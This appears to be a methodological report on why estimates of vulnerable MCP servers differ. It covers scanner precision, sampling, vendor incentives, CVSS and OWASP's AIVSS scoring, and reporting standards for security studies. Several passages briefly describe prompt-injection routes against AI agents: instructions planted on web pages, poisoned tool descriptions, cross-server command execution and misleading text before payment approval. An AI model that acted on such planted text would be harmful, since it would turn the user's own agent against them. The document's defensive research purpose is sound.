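Chen and colleagues checked a sample of scanner alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. That result applies to alerts, while the 96.89% is the share of servers flagged, so halving the 96.89% wouldn't give the share of servers with a real problem. Suppose 40% of alerts are correct. If every flagged server had one alert, about 39% of servers would have a real problem. If every flagged server had ten alerts and the errors were independent, the share would be over 96%. It could also be well below 39% if a few servers produced most of the alerts. Correcting the 96.89% requires the number of correct alerts on each server.

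Li and Gao's rate is simpler to correct because they checked servers. They read the code of 41 of the 377 servers they had counted as vulnerable in the registry mcp.so and found that four were not. If the share of errors is similar in the other registries, the rate falls only from 2.7% to 2.4%.

This precision of 90% is much higher than in *Agent Smith in Action*, where analysts confirmed only 19% of the reports from the same scanner, Semgrep. Li and Gao kept a finding only if it was inside a tool's code, which probably removed many false alarms. They also counted a flaw as confirmed if they could see a tool's argument reach a dangerous function without a check, while the analysts in *Agent Smith in Action* had to produce the harmful effect in a sandbox.

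The other rates can't be corrected from what their publishers released. Enkrypt AI's 32% would fall to Li and Gao's 2.7% if only about one in twelve of the servers it flagged really had a critical flaw. Other scanners have been about that inaccurate. In the registry census, one in six command injection findings was correct, and Oliveira and Fiser confirmed one in 25 of the findings they sampled. Enkrypt AI claims no false positives, which would mean its rate needs no reduction. Without a labelled sample, there is no way to tell whether 32% or 2.7% is closer to the truth.

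TrendAI describes its 2,259 servers as having "confirmed security issues", but "confirmed" probably doesn't mean that a person checked the issues. These servers have 4,982 issues, and the servers with only missing authentication add at least 3,573 more. That makes about 8,600 issues on 9,695 servers, almost exactly the rate that the first Gemini pass reported across the full 19,000. The follow-up therefore seems to use the findings as they were before checks removed most of them.

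### Aligning the population

Li and Gao's results by registry give some idea of how much the choice of population matters. Using the same scanner in the same weeks of 2025, they found vulnerabilities in 4.4% of the servers from mcp.so and 1.2% of those from MCP Store. They suggest that MCP Store may vet its servers better, but it also had the highest share of empty listings and of projects without a README file, which seems inconsistent with careful vetting. Its rate may be lower simply because its servers contain less code.

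Either way, changing the registry moved the rate by a factor of less than four, while the rates in the main table differ by a factor of 36.

Enkrypt AI scanned the "top" 1,000 servers and reported a critical flaw in 32%, while Hasan and colleagues required ten stars and reported a vulnerability of any severity in 7.2%. Both samples favoured popular servers, so popularity doesn't explain the gap. Hasan and colleagues' servers date from March 2025 or earlier, so Enkrypt AI's sample may include newer and larger ones, but most of the difference probably comes from the detectors.

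The 7.2% also depends on which projects count as MCP servers. SonarQube found nothing in the 61 servers that established companies maintain for their own products. The five projects with more than five vulnerabilities each were all larger applications that had added MCP as an extra feature. In those projects, 85% of the findings were in deployment configuration files, so some of these findings may have little to do with MCP.

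TrendAI concludes that a server's popularity doesn't indicate how secure it is, since the average number of issues per server hardly varies with star count. However, it seems to have averaged only over servers that had issues. Such an average can't show whether popular servers are more or less likely to have any issues.

Most of the difference that remains after these four steps comes from disagreement between detectors. Settling it would require running the detectors on the same servers. Without lists of what each company scanned, outsiders can't even compare two companies' results for the servers both scanned.

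### Pynt's 9% and 92%

The 92% rate that often appears alongside these figures was not measured. It comes from the API security company Pynt, whose researcher Golan Yosef assessed more than 280 popular servers. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, 13% accepted input from sources an attacker could control, such as web pages and emails. About 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code. The 9% that did both counted as high-risk.

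Yosef then estimated the chance that a set of several servers would be exploitable. He didn't disclose the formula. Two simple ones, both of which assume that people choose servers at random, give much lower results:

| Servers in use | Pynt's estimate | At least one high-risk server | Unsafe input and sensitive capability anywhere in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
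| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

The third column is 1 − 0.91ⁿ, where n is the number of servers. The last column also includes sets in which one server takes in the attacker's text and another carries out the action. If 13% of servers have unsafe input, 72% have a sensitive capability and 9% have both, its formula is 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ. This subtracts the sets with no unsafe input and the sets with no sensitive capability, then adds back the sets with neither, because they were subtracted twice.

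Pynt's estimates for three, five and ten servers are close to what a 22% risk per server would give. They may include some risk from interactions between servers that the published shares don't capture. The idea that combining servers adds risk is sound, since Yosef demonstrated attacks in which input to one server made another run commands, but the 92% estimate for ten servers depends on an unknown model.

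The figure's meaning has also changed as it has been cited. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes it as the chance that a configuration is vulnerable. Enkrypt AI cites a 92% "probability of a successful exploit" with ten plugins, which is a much stronger claim because an attacker would also have to find the vulnerable system and exploit it.

### Do vendors inflate their rates?

Companies that sell protection benefit if customers think MCP servers are dangerous, and this plausibly affects what they publish. Enkrypt AI announced its 32% figure in the same post that launched its scanner. PointGuard AI uses its 85% figure to argue for governance and runtime control, which it sells. Securin calls its command injection findings "live, exploitable vulnerabilities" but does not describe testing any of them.

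A published rate can also cover many more servers than the detailed findings do. ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* reports Backslash Security's claim that around half of more than 15,000 servers are dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built. The most common problem, accepting connections from anyone on the local network, affected "hundreds" of servers, and "dozens" allowed arbitrary commands. Together these are probably less than a tenth of the total, and the article doesn't describe what is wrong with the rest of the flawed servers. Backslash launched a free self-assessment tool at about the same time.

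However, Oliveira and Fiser work for a vendor and published one of the lowest estimates in the table. They spent most of their report explaining why their initial count of 17,558 vulnerabilities was wrong. Island also said that its priority findings were not confirmed vulnerabilities, and VirusTotal's 8% is fairly low for a figure meant to attract attention.

The 96.89% rate from an academic paper is weaker evidence against commercial bias than it seems. Chen and colleagues present it as the output of existing scanners, which they argue are unreliable, and not as their own estimate of how many servers are vulnerable. It therefore doesn't show that academics exaggerate as much as vendors do.

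*Agent Smith in Action* ran commercial and academic scanners on the same servers, which is a better test of whether companies build their scanners to produce high numbers. The comparison gives no sign that they do. Tencent's scanner produced the most reports and Cisco's the fewest, with the academic scanner in between, though Cisco's ran in a mode that doesn't look for injection flaws.

Commercial interest probably has more effect on which numbers a company publishes and how it describes them. TrendAI published an estimate of under 9% in a report about the limits of AI review, and figures of 60% and 23% from the same scan in a report that ends by recommending its own products. News sites can add to this effect. ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Thousands of MCP Servers* (2026) describes all 5,832 servers as vulnerable to "critical security flaws", although most of them only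 lacked authentication, which TrendAI itself didn't consider alarming enough to flag a server.

Many academics also have an interest in the results, because they build scanners and want to show that theirs are needed, and some sell one. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) discloses that an author runs a commercial MCP scanner. Sorting the table into academic and commercial rows is therefore less informative than checking which rows include a test of the findings.

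### Do academics undercount?

The opposite explanation is that academic rates are low because the detection rules behind them are narrow, and the evidence for this is quite strong. Hasan and colleagues found eight types of vulnerability with SonarQube, but not command injection or path traversal. Every other study that breaks down its results found at least one of these two. It is much more likely that SonarQube missed these flaws than that none of the 583 servers had them.

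Their second tool, mcp-scan, has a similar problem because it reads tools' descriptions and not their code. While setting it up, the researchers noticed a server that required full access to the user's disk, which mcp-scan did not flag. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. It detected four, all with poisoned descriptions. These were deliberate attacks and not coding errors, but a tool that misses 116 of 120 can't support a claim that such problems are rare.

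Li and Gao also left a lot out. Their scanner covers only three programming languages and doesn't recognise tools that a program adds in a loop. Semgrep itself seems to miss many flaws, since it found at most 18% of the confirmed single-tool flaws in *Agent Smith in Action* (27 of at least 149). At least nine of the 100 servers in that study's sample had a confirmed flaw, counting only those with confirmed chains. That is more than three times Li and Gao's rate, though the sample was balanced by source and language and the study counted some servers that run commands by design.

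Some academic studies use broad rules. Chen and colleagues included scanners that flag almost everything, and the academic scanner SCAN-MCP reported an average of 2.7 findings per server. Low rates also occur outside academia. Oliveira and Fiser asked a language model to look for every possible vulnerability, but their rate is low because they rejected most of what it found.

A low rate can therefore come from a scanner that misses flaws or from reviewers who remove false alarms. Hasan and colleagues' 7.2% is low mostly because the scanner missed flaws, Oliveira and Fiser's estimate mostly because reviewers removed false alarms, and Li and Gao's 2.7% for both reasons. The last two rates are both a little over 2% after correction, but this is weak evidence that the true rate is about 2%, because both methods could miss many of the same flaws and neither team measured how many flaws its first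 scan had missed.

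## Shared standards for comparable figures

The published MCP rates differ partly because each publisher decided for itself what to call a flaw, how to record it and how to rate its severity. Shared standards exist for all three choices and can remove some differences between reports, but a study that follows them all can still use a biased sample or an inaccurate scanner.

### Names for flaws

Two studies can use CWE numbers to count the same type of error, as long as both use the same version of the list. According to MITRE, version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three, including CWE-613, for login sessions that stay valid too long. A study of yearly trends might show this error disappearing from new records, even if developers kept making it.

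The list has few entries specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, groups 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list, and 13 of those are ordinary errors such as path traversal. The other four cover recognition systems that can be fooled by altered input, unchecked model output, prompts that mix instructions with outside data, and unsafe model settings.

Analysts can also choose different CWE numbers for the same flaw. The three records of the Figma server's flaw, for example, are labelled CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-420. CWE-78 is a narrower type of CWE-77, so a study that groups narrow types under broader ones would put two of the three records together. If the study published both the original label and the group, readers could undo the grouping.

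The category numbers on OWASP's list are less stable. Shifat and colleagues used the 2025 edition, and SC Media gives the 2026 order. Only the first two categories, prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, have the same numbers in both editions.

| Position | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
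| 6 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |

Without a year, "OWASP risk number 3" could therefore refer to either of two very different problems. The ranking is also a poor guide to how often each problem occurs. OWASP (2026) used thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it.

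### One flaw in five formats

Other standards record where a flaw is, which versions have it and which products it affects. The flaw in the Figma server illustrates how they fit together. The application in the last two rows is invented.

| Standard | What it would record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | The type of error: operating-system command injection | Whether this instance is real |
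| SARIF | The scanner and its version, the rule that matched, and the file and line | Whether the finding is correct |
| OSV | The package, the affected versions and the fixed version, 0.6.3 | Who uses the package |
| Software bill of materials | An application contains version 0.6.2 of the package | Whether the application runs the faulty function |
| VEX | The application's supplier considers it affected, or not affected for a stated reason | Whether the supplier is right |

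SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, is a common format for scanner output. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1.0 in 2020. A SARIF file can record that a check was inconclusive or that a scan failed to finish, so it could have recorded the cases where ModelScan gave no verdict. But scanners may omit these entries, and a missing entry can look like a clean result.

SARIF also allows a fingerprint for each finding, which helps a program identify the finding after its line number changes. Scanners compute fingerprints differently, so they are of little use for matching findings between scanners. Version 2.1.0 has no standard fields for the prompt, model version or number of runs used by scanners based on language models. Developers can add custom fields for this information, but other programs may not be able to interpret them.

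**OSV** is a machine-readable format for advisories, maintained by OpenSSF. A record can list a flaw's other identifiers, so a program could count the Figma flaw once if its record listed both CVE numbers. The format works best for packages with version numbers, but a remote MCP server or a skill copied from another repository may have neither a package name nor a version.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. If a study published one for each project it scanned, another team could check the same versions against later advisories. The two main formats can also list the models and datasets a product uses, CycloneDX since version 1.5 (2023) and SPDX since version 3.0 (2024). But a provider can change a hosted model or a remote server's tools without changing the name. Ordinary lists also miss components, as the tests on Gym and on libraries inside Python packages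 showed.

**VEX** (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) lets a supplier state whether a known vulnerability affects its product. The four possible statuses are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. If the invented application never calls the server's faulty function, its supplier could mark it "not affected" and give that reason. A count of affected products could then exclude the application. However, the statement depends on the supplier's analysis, and reachability analysis can be wrong, as the test on asciinema showed. VEX also covers only disclosed vulnerabilities.

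### How a CVSS score is built

The Figma flaw's scores range from 7.5 to 9.8 across records that all describe the same few lines of code. The way CVSS works can explain a gap this large.

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. An assessor chooses a value for each from a short list, and each choice corresponds to a number. If the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the score is:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
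- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- **base score = impact + exploitability**, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. AV stands for where the attacker must be, AC for how complex the attack is, PR for what privileges it requires and UI for whether another person must take part. The eighth metric, scope, records whether the damage spreads to other components. If it does, the formula changes.

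For a flaw that a remote attacker without privileges can use to take full control, two of these choices produce the following scores:

| Attack complexity | Another person must take part | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low | Yes | 8.8 | High |
| High | No | 8.1 | High |
| High | Yes | 7.5 | High |

The top and bottom rows match two of the Figma flaw's published scores. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about these choices for an AI agent. For example, if an attacker plants instructions on a web page and a user's agent later reads them, the user has in one sense taken part by giving the agent a task, but has not approved anything harmful.

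Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. OWASP considers the ratings for other systems particularly important for agents, because a compromised agent can often reach other systems through its tools. OWASP also warns that the two versions' metrics are not directly comparable, so a report should state which version it used. Publishing the eight or more choices behind each score would let readers see exactly where two assessors differed.

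### How often assessors disagree

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares NVD's scores for 44,180 CVEs with those from the organisations that assigned the CVE numbers. For 194 of 266 assigners (73%), the two sets of scores differed on at least one metric for the median CVE. If CVEs scored only by the assigner are counted as agreements, the share falls to 48% of 288 assigners. Most of the disagreement was about impact, attack complexity and user interaction, which are also the judgments on which the Figma scores differ.

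A single organisation's ratings can also be inconsistent. Microsoft, for example, rated one CVE medium and another critical, although their descriptions were identical. A short description can fit two different flaws, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that some differences in rating are justified. They also found that consistency has improved since 2025.

Individual assessors also change their ratings over time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and followed up with 59 of them. In the follow-up, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had in the original survey.

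NVD publishes how often some assigners' CVSS metric values match its own. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) shows agreement on 140 of 176 metric values, or 79.5%, for HackerOne, a bug bounty company. If each metric matched independently at that rate, all eight would match for only 16% of CVEs. For one CVE, HackerOne rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity low, while NIST rated both high because the record mentioned nothing that would limit them. Those two changes alone raise the score from 6.3 (medium) to 8.3 (high).

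Such comparisons may become harder for newer records, because NIST no longer routinely adds a second score.

### Severity and the chance of attack

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. These probabilities can be added. If 200 vulnerabilities in AI packages each had a 1% probability, one would expect attacks on about two of them in that time. Adding or averaging CVSS scores has no comparable meaning.

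Lists of exploited vulnerabilities, such as CISA's catalogue, record past attacks, so a listed flaw is clearly urgent. The lists may omit flaws that are being attacked without anyone having noticed. EPSS and CISA's catalogue both depend on CVE numbers, so neither covers the many flaws in MCP servers and agent skills that never receive one.

These measures capture different things, and a report should not merge them without explanation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares several scoring systems and notes earlier criticism that the CVSS formula lacks justification and that its specifications are vague.

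### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has proposed a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. An assessor rates ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself, as 0, 0.5 or 1. In version 0.8, OWASP combines them as follows:

**AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M**

F is the sum of the ten factors. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, T is 0.97 and M is 1.

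In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false information in the database that a public relations agent relies on. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5, so the agent's capabilities add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1 points. The final score is 8.9, at the top of the "high" band.

The idea behind the formula is reasonable, because a flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts without approval than in a program that only displays text. But the formula also compresses the scale. For an agent with the same factors and default settings, it gives these results:

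| CVSS score | AIVSS score |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (low) | 7.8 (high) |
| 4.0 (medium) | 8.4 (high) |
| 6.2 (medium) | 9.0 (critical) |
| 8.0 (high) | 9.5 (critical) |

Any flaw in such an agent would rate at least "high". This may correctly reflect how dangerous the agent is, but it makes the rating less useful for deciding which flaw to fix first. OWASP advises that when the added points are large, limiting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

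The formula has also changed between versions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score with the sum of the factors. One attack, which plants misleading text before a user authorises a payment, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. Its score was 7.2 (high) under version 0.5 and would be between 9.2 and 9.4 (critical) under version 0.8, depending on how an assessor rates the one factor that differs between the two versions. With strong protections, the version 0.8 score would be at most 6.3 (medium).

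### What "critical" can mean

AIVSS uses the same names and thresholds for its severity bands as CVSS, but OWASP warns that the scores are not directly comparable. A vendor that switched from CVSS to AIVSS could therefore report far more critical flaws in unchanged software.

Many studies of AI software rate findings on their own scales. *Same Name, Different Server* gives every finding in a class the same severity. It rates a server that accepts connections from anyone as "high" whether the server can delete files or only report the weather. TrendAI, by contrast, did not consider missing authentication serious enough to flag a server. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) gives each CWE type a risk index and combines severity with the number of times each type occurs, so its score describes a whole repository instead of a single flaw.

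*SkillVetBench* (2026) rated agent skills with both CVSS 4.0 and a language model. Skills that expose data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84, but the language model classified them as suspicious. The paper presents this as a danger that CVSS misses, but the gap alone is not enough to determine which rating is right. The average CVSS score for command injection was 4.16, although every published score for the command injection vulnerability in the Figma server is at least 7.5.

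Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that AI tools tend to exaggerate severity, and that outsiders can't know how somebody has installed the software or what protections surround it. Garrity's comparison of Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings supports the warning about exaggeration. "Critical" therefore has a similar meaning in two reports only if they used the same scale, similar assessors and the same assumptions about how people run the software.

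### A minimum report

Formats and severity scales don't show how a study chose its software or how often its findings were wrong. Reporting ten items would address most of the problems that make published rates hard to compare.

| Item | What to publish | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| Population and attrition | The source list, its date and the losses at each step | Work out how much the unexamined software could change the rate |
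| Unit | What counts as one item, and the treatment of copies and versions | Match the numerator to the denominator |
| Definition and confirmation | Which flaws count, what the attacker can do and how far reviewers checked | Separate scanner findings from working attacks |
| Tools | Versions of scanners, rules and models, with prompts, settings and number of runs | Repeat the scan |
| Precision | A figure for each class of flaw, with an interval | Remove false alarms from the rate |
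| Recall or miss rate | An estimate, or a statement that nobody measured it | Judge how many flaws are missing |
| Undecided cases | Their number and their effect on the rate | Recalculate the rate with a different treatment |
| Severity | The scale, its version, the assessor and each choice behind a score | Apply another scale |
| Disclosure outcome | How many flaws maintainers accepted, rejected, fixed or have yet to answer, on a stated date | Compare researchers' judgments with maintainers' |
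| Released data | Labels, code versions and scanner output, or the reason for withholding them | Check the result |

A short table and a data file would be enough for most of these items. Of the items almost any study could provide, precision takes the most work, because people have to check a random sample of findings. If half of 100 checked findings are correct, the 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. With 400 findings, it is about 45% to 55%. Since precision varies so much between classes, checking 100 findings from one important class may be more useful than checking 400 spread over many.

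Recall is much harder to measure, so the minimum should allow an honest "not measured".

### Comparison with medical tests

Medical researchers have a similar checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). Its 2015 version has 30 items. A scanner corresponds to the medical test, a server to the patient, and reviewers' labels to the reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease.

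Many of the ten items closely match items in STARD. STARD calls for researchers to describe how they selected patients, report how many they lost at each stage, explain how they handled unclear results and give confidence intervals for the test's accuracy. It also calls for a table comparing the test's results with the reference standard. For many scanner studies, half of that table would be empty because reviewers checked only what the scanner had flagged.

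Some STARD items would be useful in the minimum report, such as whether the people who applied the reference standard already knew the test result. A reviewer who knows that a scanner flagged a line may look harder for a reason to agree. The reviewers for *After the Party* did not see the scanners' results, which makes their labels more convincing in this respect.

Another standard is registration, which means publicly recording a study's plan, ideally before the work begins. If TrendAI had registered its definition of a vulnerable server in advance, readers could tell whether it chose its headline figure after seeing the results.

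The comparison has limits. STARD is for studies of a test's accuracy, so a report on how common flaws are needs more detail about the population. Software is also harder to count than patients because people can copy it thousands of times. Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on the security boundary the developer declared, and a diagnosis doesn't usually depend on anything similar. Publishing a list of vulnerable software can also help attackers, a risk that a list of anonymous patients doesn't carry.

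### Two reports measured against the list

*Same Name, Different Server* does well on most of the items:

| Item | What the study provides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Population and attrition | All 21,643 registry entries from August 2026, with reasons for the losses | Whether the 34% without code differ from the rest |
| Unit | Servers, with a separate count of findings | How many servers share copied code |
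| Definition and confirmation | 31 patterns in eight classes, checked by reading code | Whether attacks would work |
| Tools | All patterns and settings in one released file | Little |
| Precision | Seven classes, each with an interval | Whether a second reviewer would agree |
| Recall or miss rate | Two missed flaws in 120 files | Recall across the registry |
| Undecided cases | A rule that counts them as false alarms | How many there were |
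| Severity | A fixed rating for each class | How individual flaws would score on CVSS |
| Disclosure outcome | Private reports of passwords and keys that seemed to work | How many other findings maintainers would accept |
| Released data | Anonymised tables, labelling rules and scanner settings | Which servers have each flaw |

The number of undecided cases could greatly affect the results. If ten of the 35 command injection findings that the author rejected were undecidable, precision could be anywhere from 17% to 40%, and the corrected rate could be more than twice the published one.

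The attrition figures in *Same Name, Different Server* are a good model. Besides the servers whose repositories were missing, the study lists 263 with no suitable files, 24 with unavailable file lists and two with blocked repositories. These four groups explain the whole difference between the number of servers with a usable GitHub address and the number scanned.

Enkrypt AI's report on 1,000 MCP servers is much harder to assess. It gives a date, a sample size and a clear unit, but explains little about the scanner's methods or accuracy. Outsiders can't estimate the scanner's precision from the few server reports Enkrypt AI released.

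The company could fix much of this without revealing how its scanner works. Suppose independent reviewers checked a random 100 of its roughly 320 flagged servers and found that 80 had a real critical flaw. The corrected rate would be about 26%, with an interval of roughly 23% to 28%. Readers would have good reason to take that rate seriously, and it would still be far above the academic rates. If the reviewers confirmed only 10, the rate would fall to about 3%.

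### The case for shared test sets

Reporting standards help readers see why two results might differ. With a shared test set, a collection of software with agreed labels, researchers can also run different scanners on the same files. Any difference in the results must then come from the scanners or how people ran them.

Lan and colleagues' benchmark for model files is a useful example. They fixed the files and scanner versions before the test, recorded a hash of each file and reviewed all 510 pairs of file and scanner. Because every scanner examined the same files, they could also test how scanners performed together, which separate totals from three companies could not have shown. Adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit caught no more malicious cases, since ModelAudit already caught them all, and removed none of its false alarms.

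Even this careful benchmark has gaps. The researchers did not record the computer's processor and memory, so others can't fully interpret the running times. The files are synthetic, so they can't be used to estimate error rates on real files. A shared test set can show which scanner is better, but correcting a published rate still requires labels from the population studied.

There are four main objections to shared sets.

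Labelling takes a lot of time. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a vulnerability report. At that rate, two people who each labelled the same 400 items would need 800 to 6,400 hours in total. Judging a single line against written rules is often much faster, but reproducing an attack can be slower. If ten scanner developers shared one labelled set, they would not each have to do similar work. Someone would still have to pay for the labelling, and companies may hesitate to fund a test on which a competitor could do better.

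Developers who know the answers can tune their scanner to the test, raising its score without improving its performance elsewhere. Language models may also have seen published vulnerabilities during training. The usual remedy is to publish part of the test set and keep the rest hidden. This works well for scanners that a neutral organisation can run on its own computers, but poorly for those that run only as remote services, because submitting a hidden file reveals it to the company. The organisation could use each hidden file once for such services and then retire it, which would raise the cost further.

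MCP servers change so quickly that a labelled set could soon be out of date. The labels would remain correct, because they describe fixed copies of the code, but the mix of flaws might no longer resemble the mix in newer servers. Yearly editions would help. Testers could also keep some old items in each edition, to show whether a scanner's score changed because of the scanner or because of the new items.

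**Exposure of targets.** A public set of real, unfixed flaws would help attackers, so organisers can instead use old versions of software whose flaws the maintainers have since fixed. Aniszczyk and colleagues similarly advise keeping working attacks private until a fix is available. However, as with delayed release of findings, a set of fixed flaws would contain few neglected projects. A smaller private set of unfixed flaws, open only to approved testers, could help fill that gap.

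These objections don't seem strong enough to justify rejecting shared sets. Tuning is the most serious, because it can make a bad scanner look good, and hidden files solve it only for scanners that outsiders can run. The other problems mostly limit how large and how current a set can be. Even a modest set would have shown whether Securin's 70% rate for command injection and the census's 1.06% reflect different servers or different detectors.

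### Who could require better reporting

Journals and conferences could require academic researchers to report the ten items, as medical journals do with STARD. Many computer science conferences already have reviewers who check whether a paper's code and data work. Checking a table of attrition, precision and undecided cases would add little to their workload. The requirement would not reach most commercial reports, which companies publish on their own websites.

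The CVE Program has some influence over both groups. For example, it could ask participants in its pilot for AI companies to publish the number of their reports that maintainers reject. Maintainers can also set conditions for reports. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that projects state what a vulnerability report must contain, such as a private demonstration of the flaw. These rules can improve individual reports, but they don't apply to a company that publishes a percentage without reporting any flaws.

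Governments could promote shared standards through purchasing or regulation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets tight deadlines for manufacturers to report and repair flaws, but setting deadlines is different from regulating how researchers calculate a vulnerability rate. A public buyer could more easily ask a vendor for its scanner's precision and recall on a shared test set before signing a contract.

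Registries and model-sharing sites are probably in the best position to act because they hold the full list of software, decide which scanners' verdicts users see, and could provide dated copies for research. NVD's public record of HackerOne's scores is a precedent. A registry could publish similar figures for each scanner, showing how often reviewers agreed with its verdicts and how often it gave none, and remove scanners whose developers refuse to take part. This would probably influence vendors more than a voluntary checklist would, because they value a place on a popular registry.
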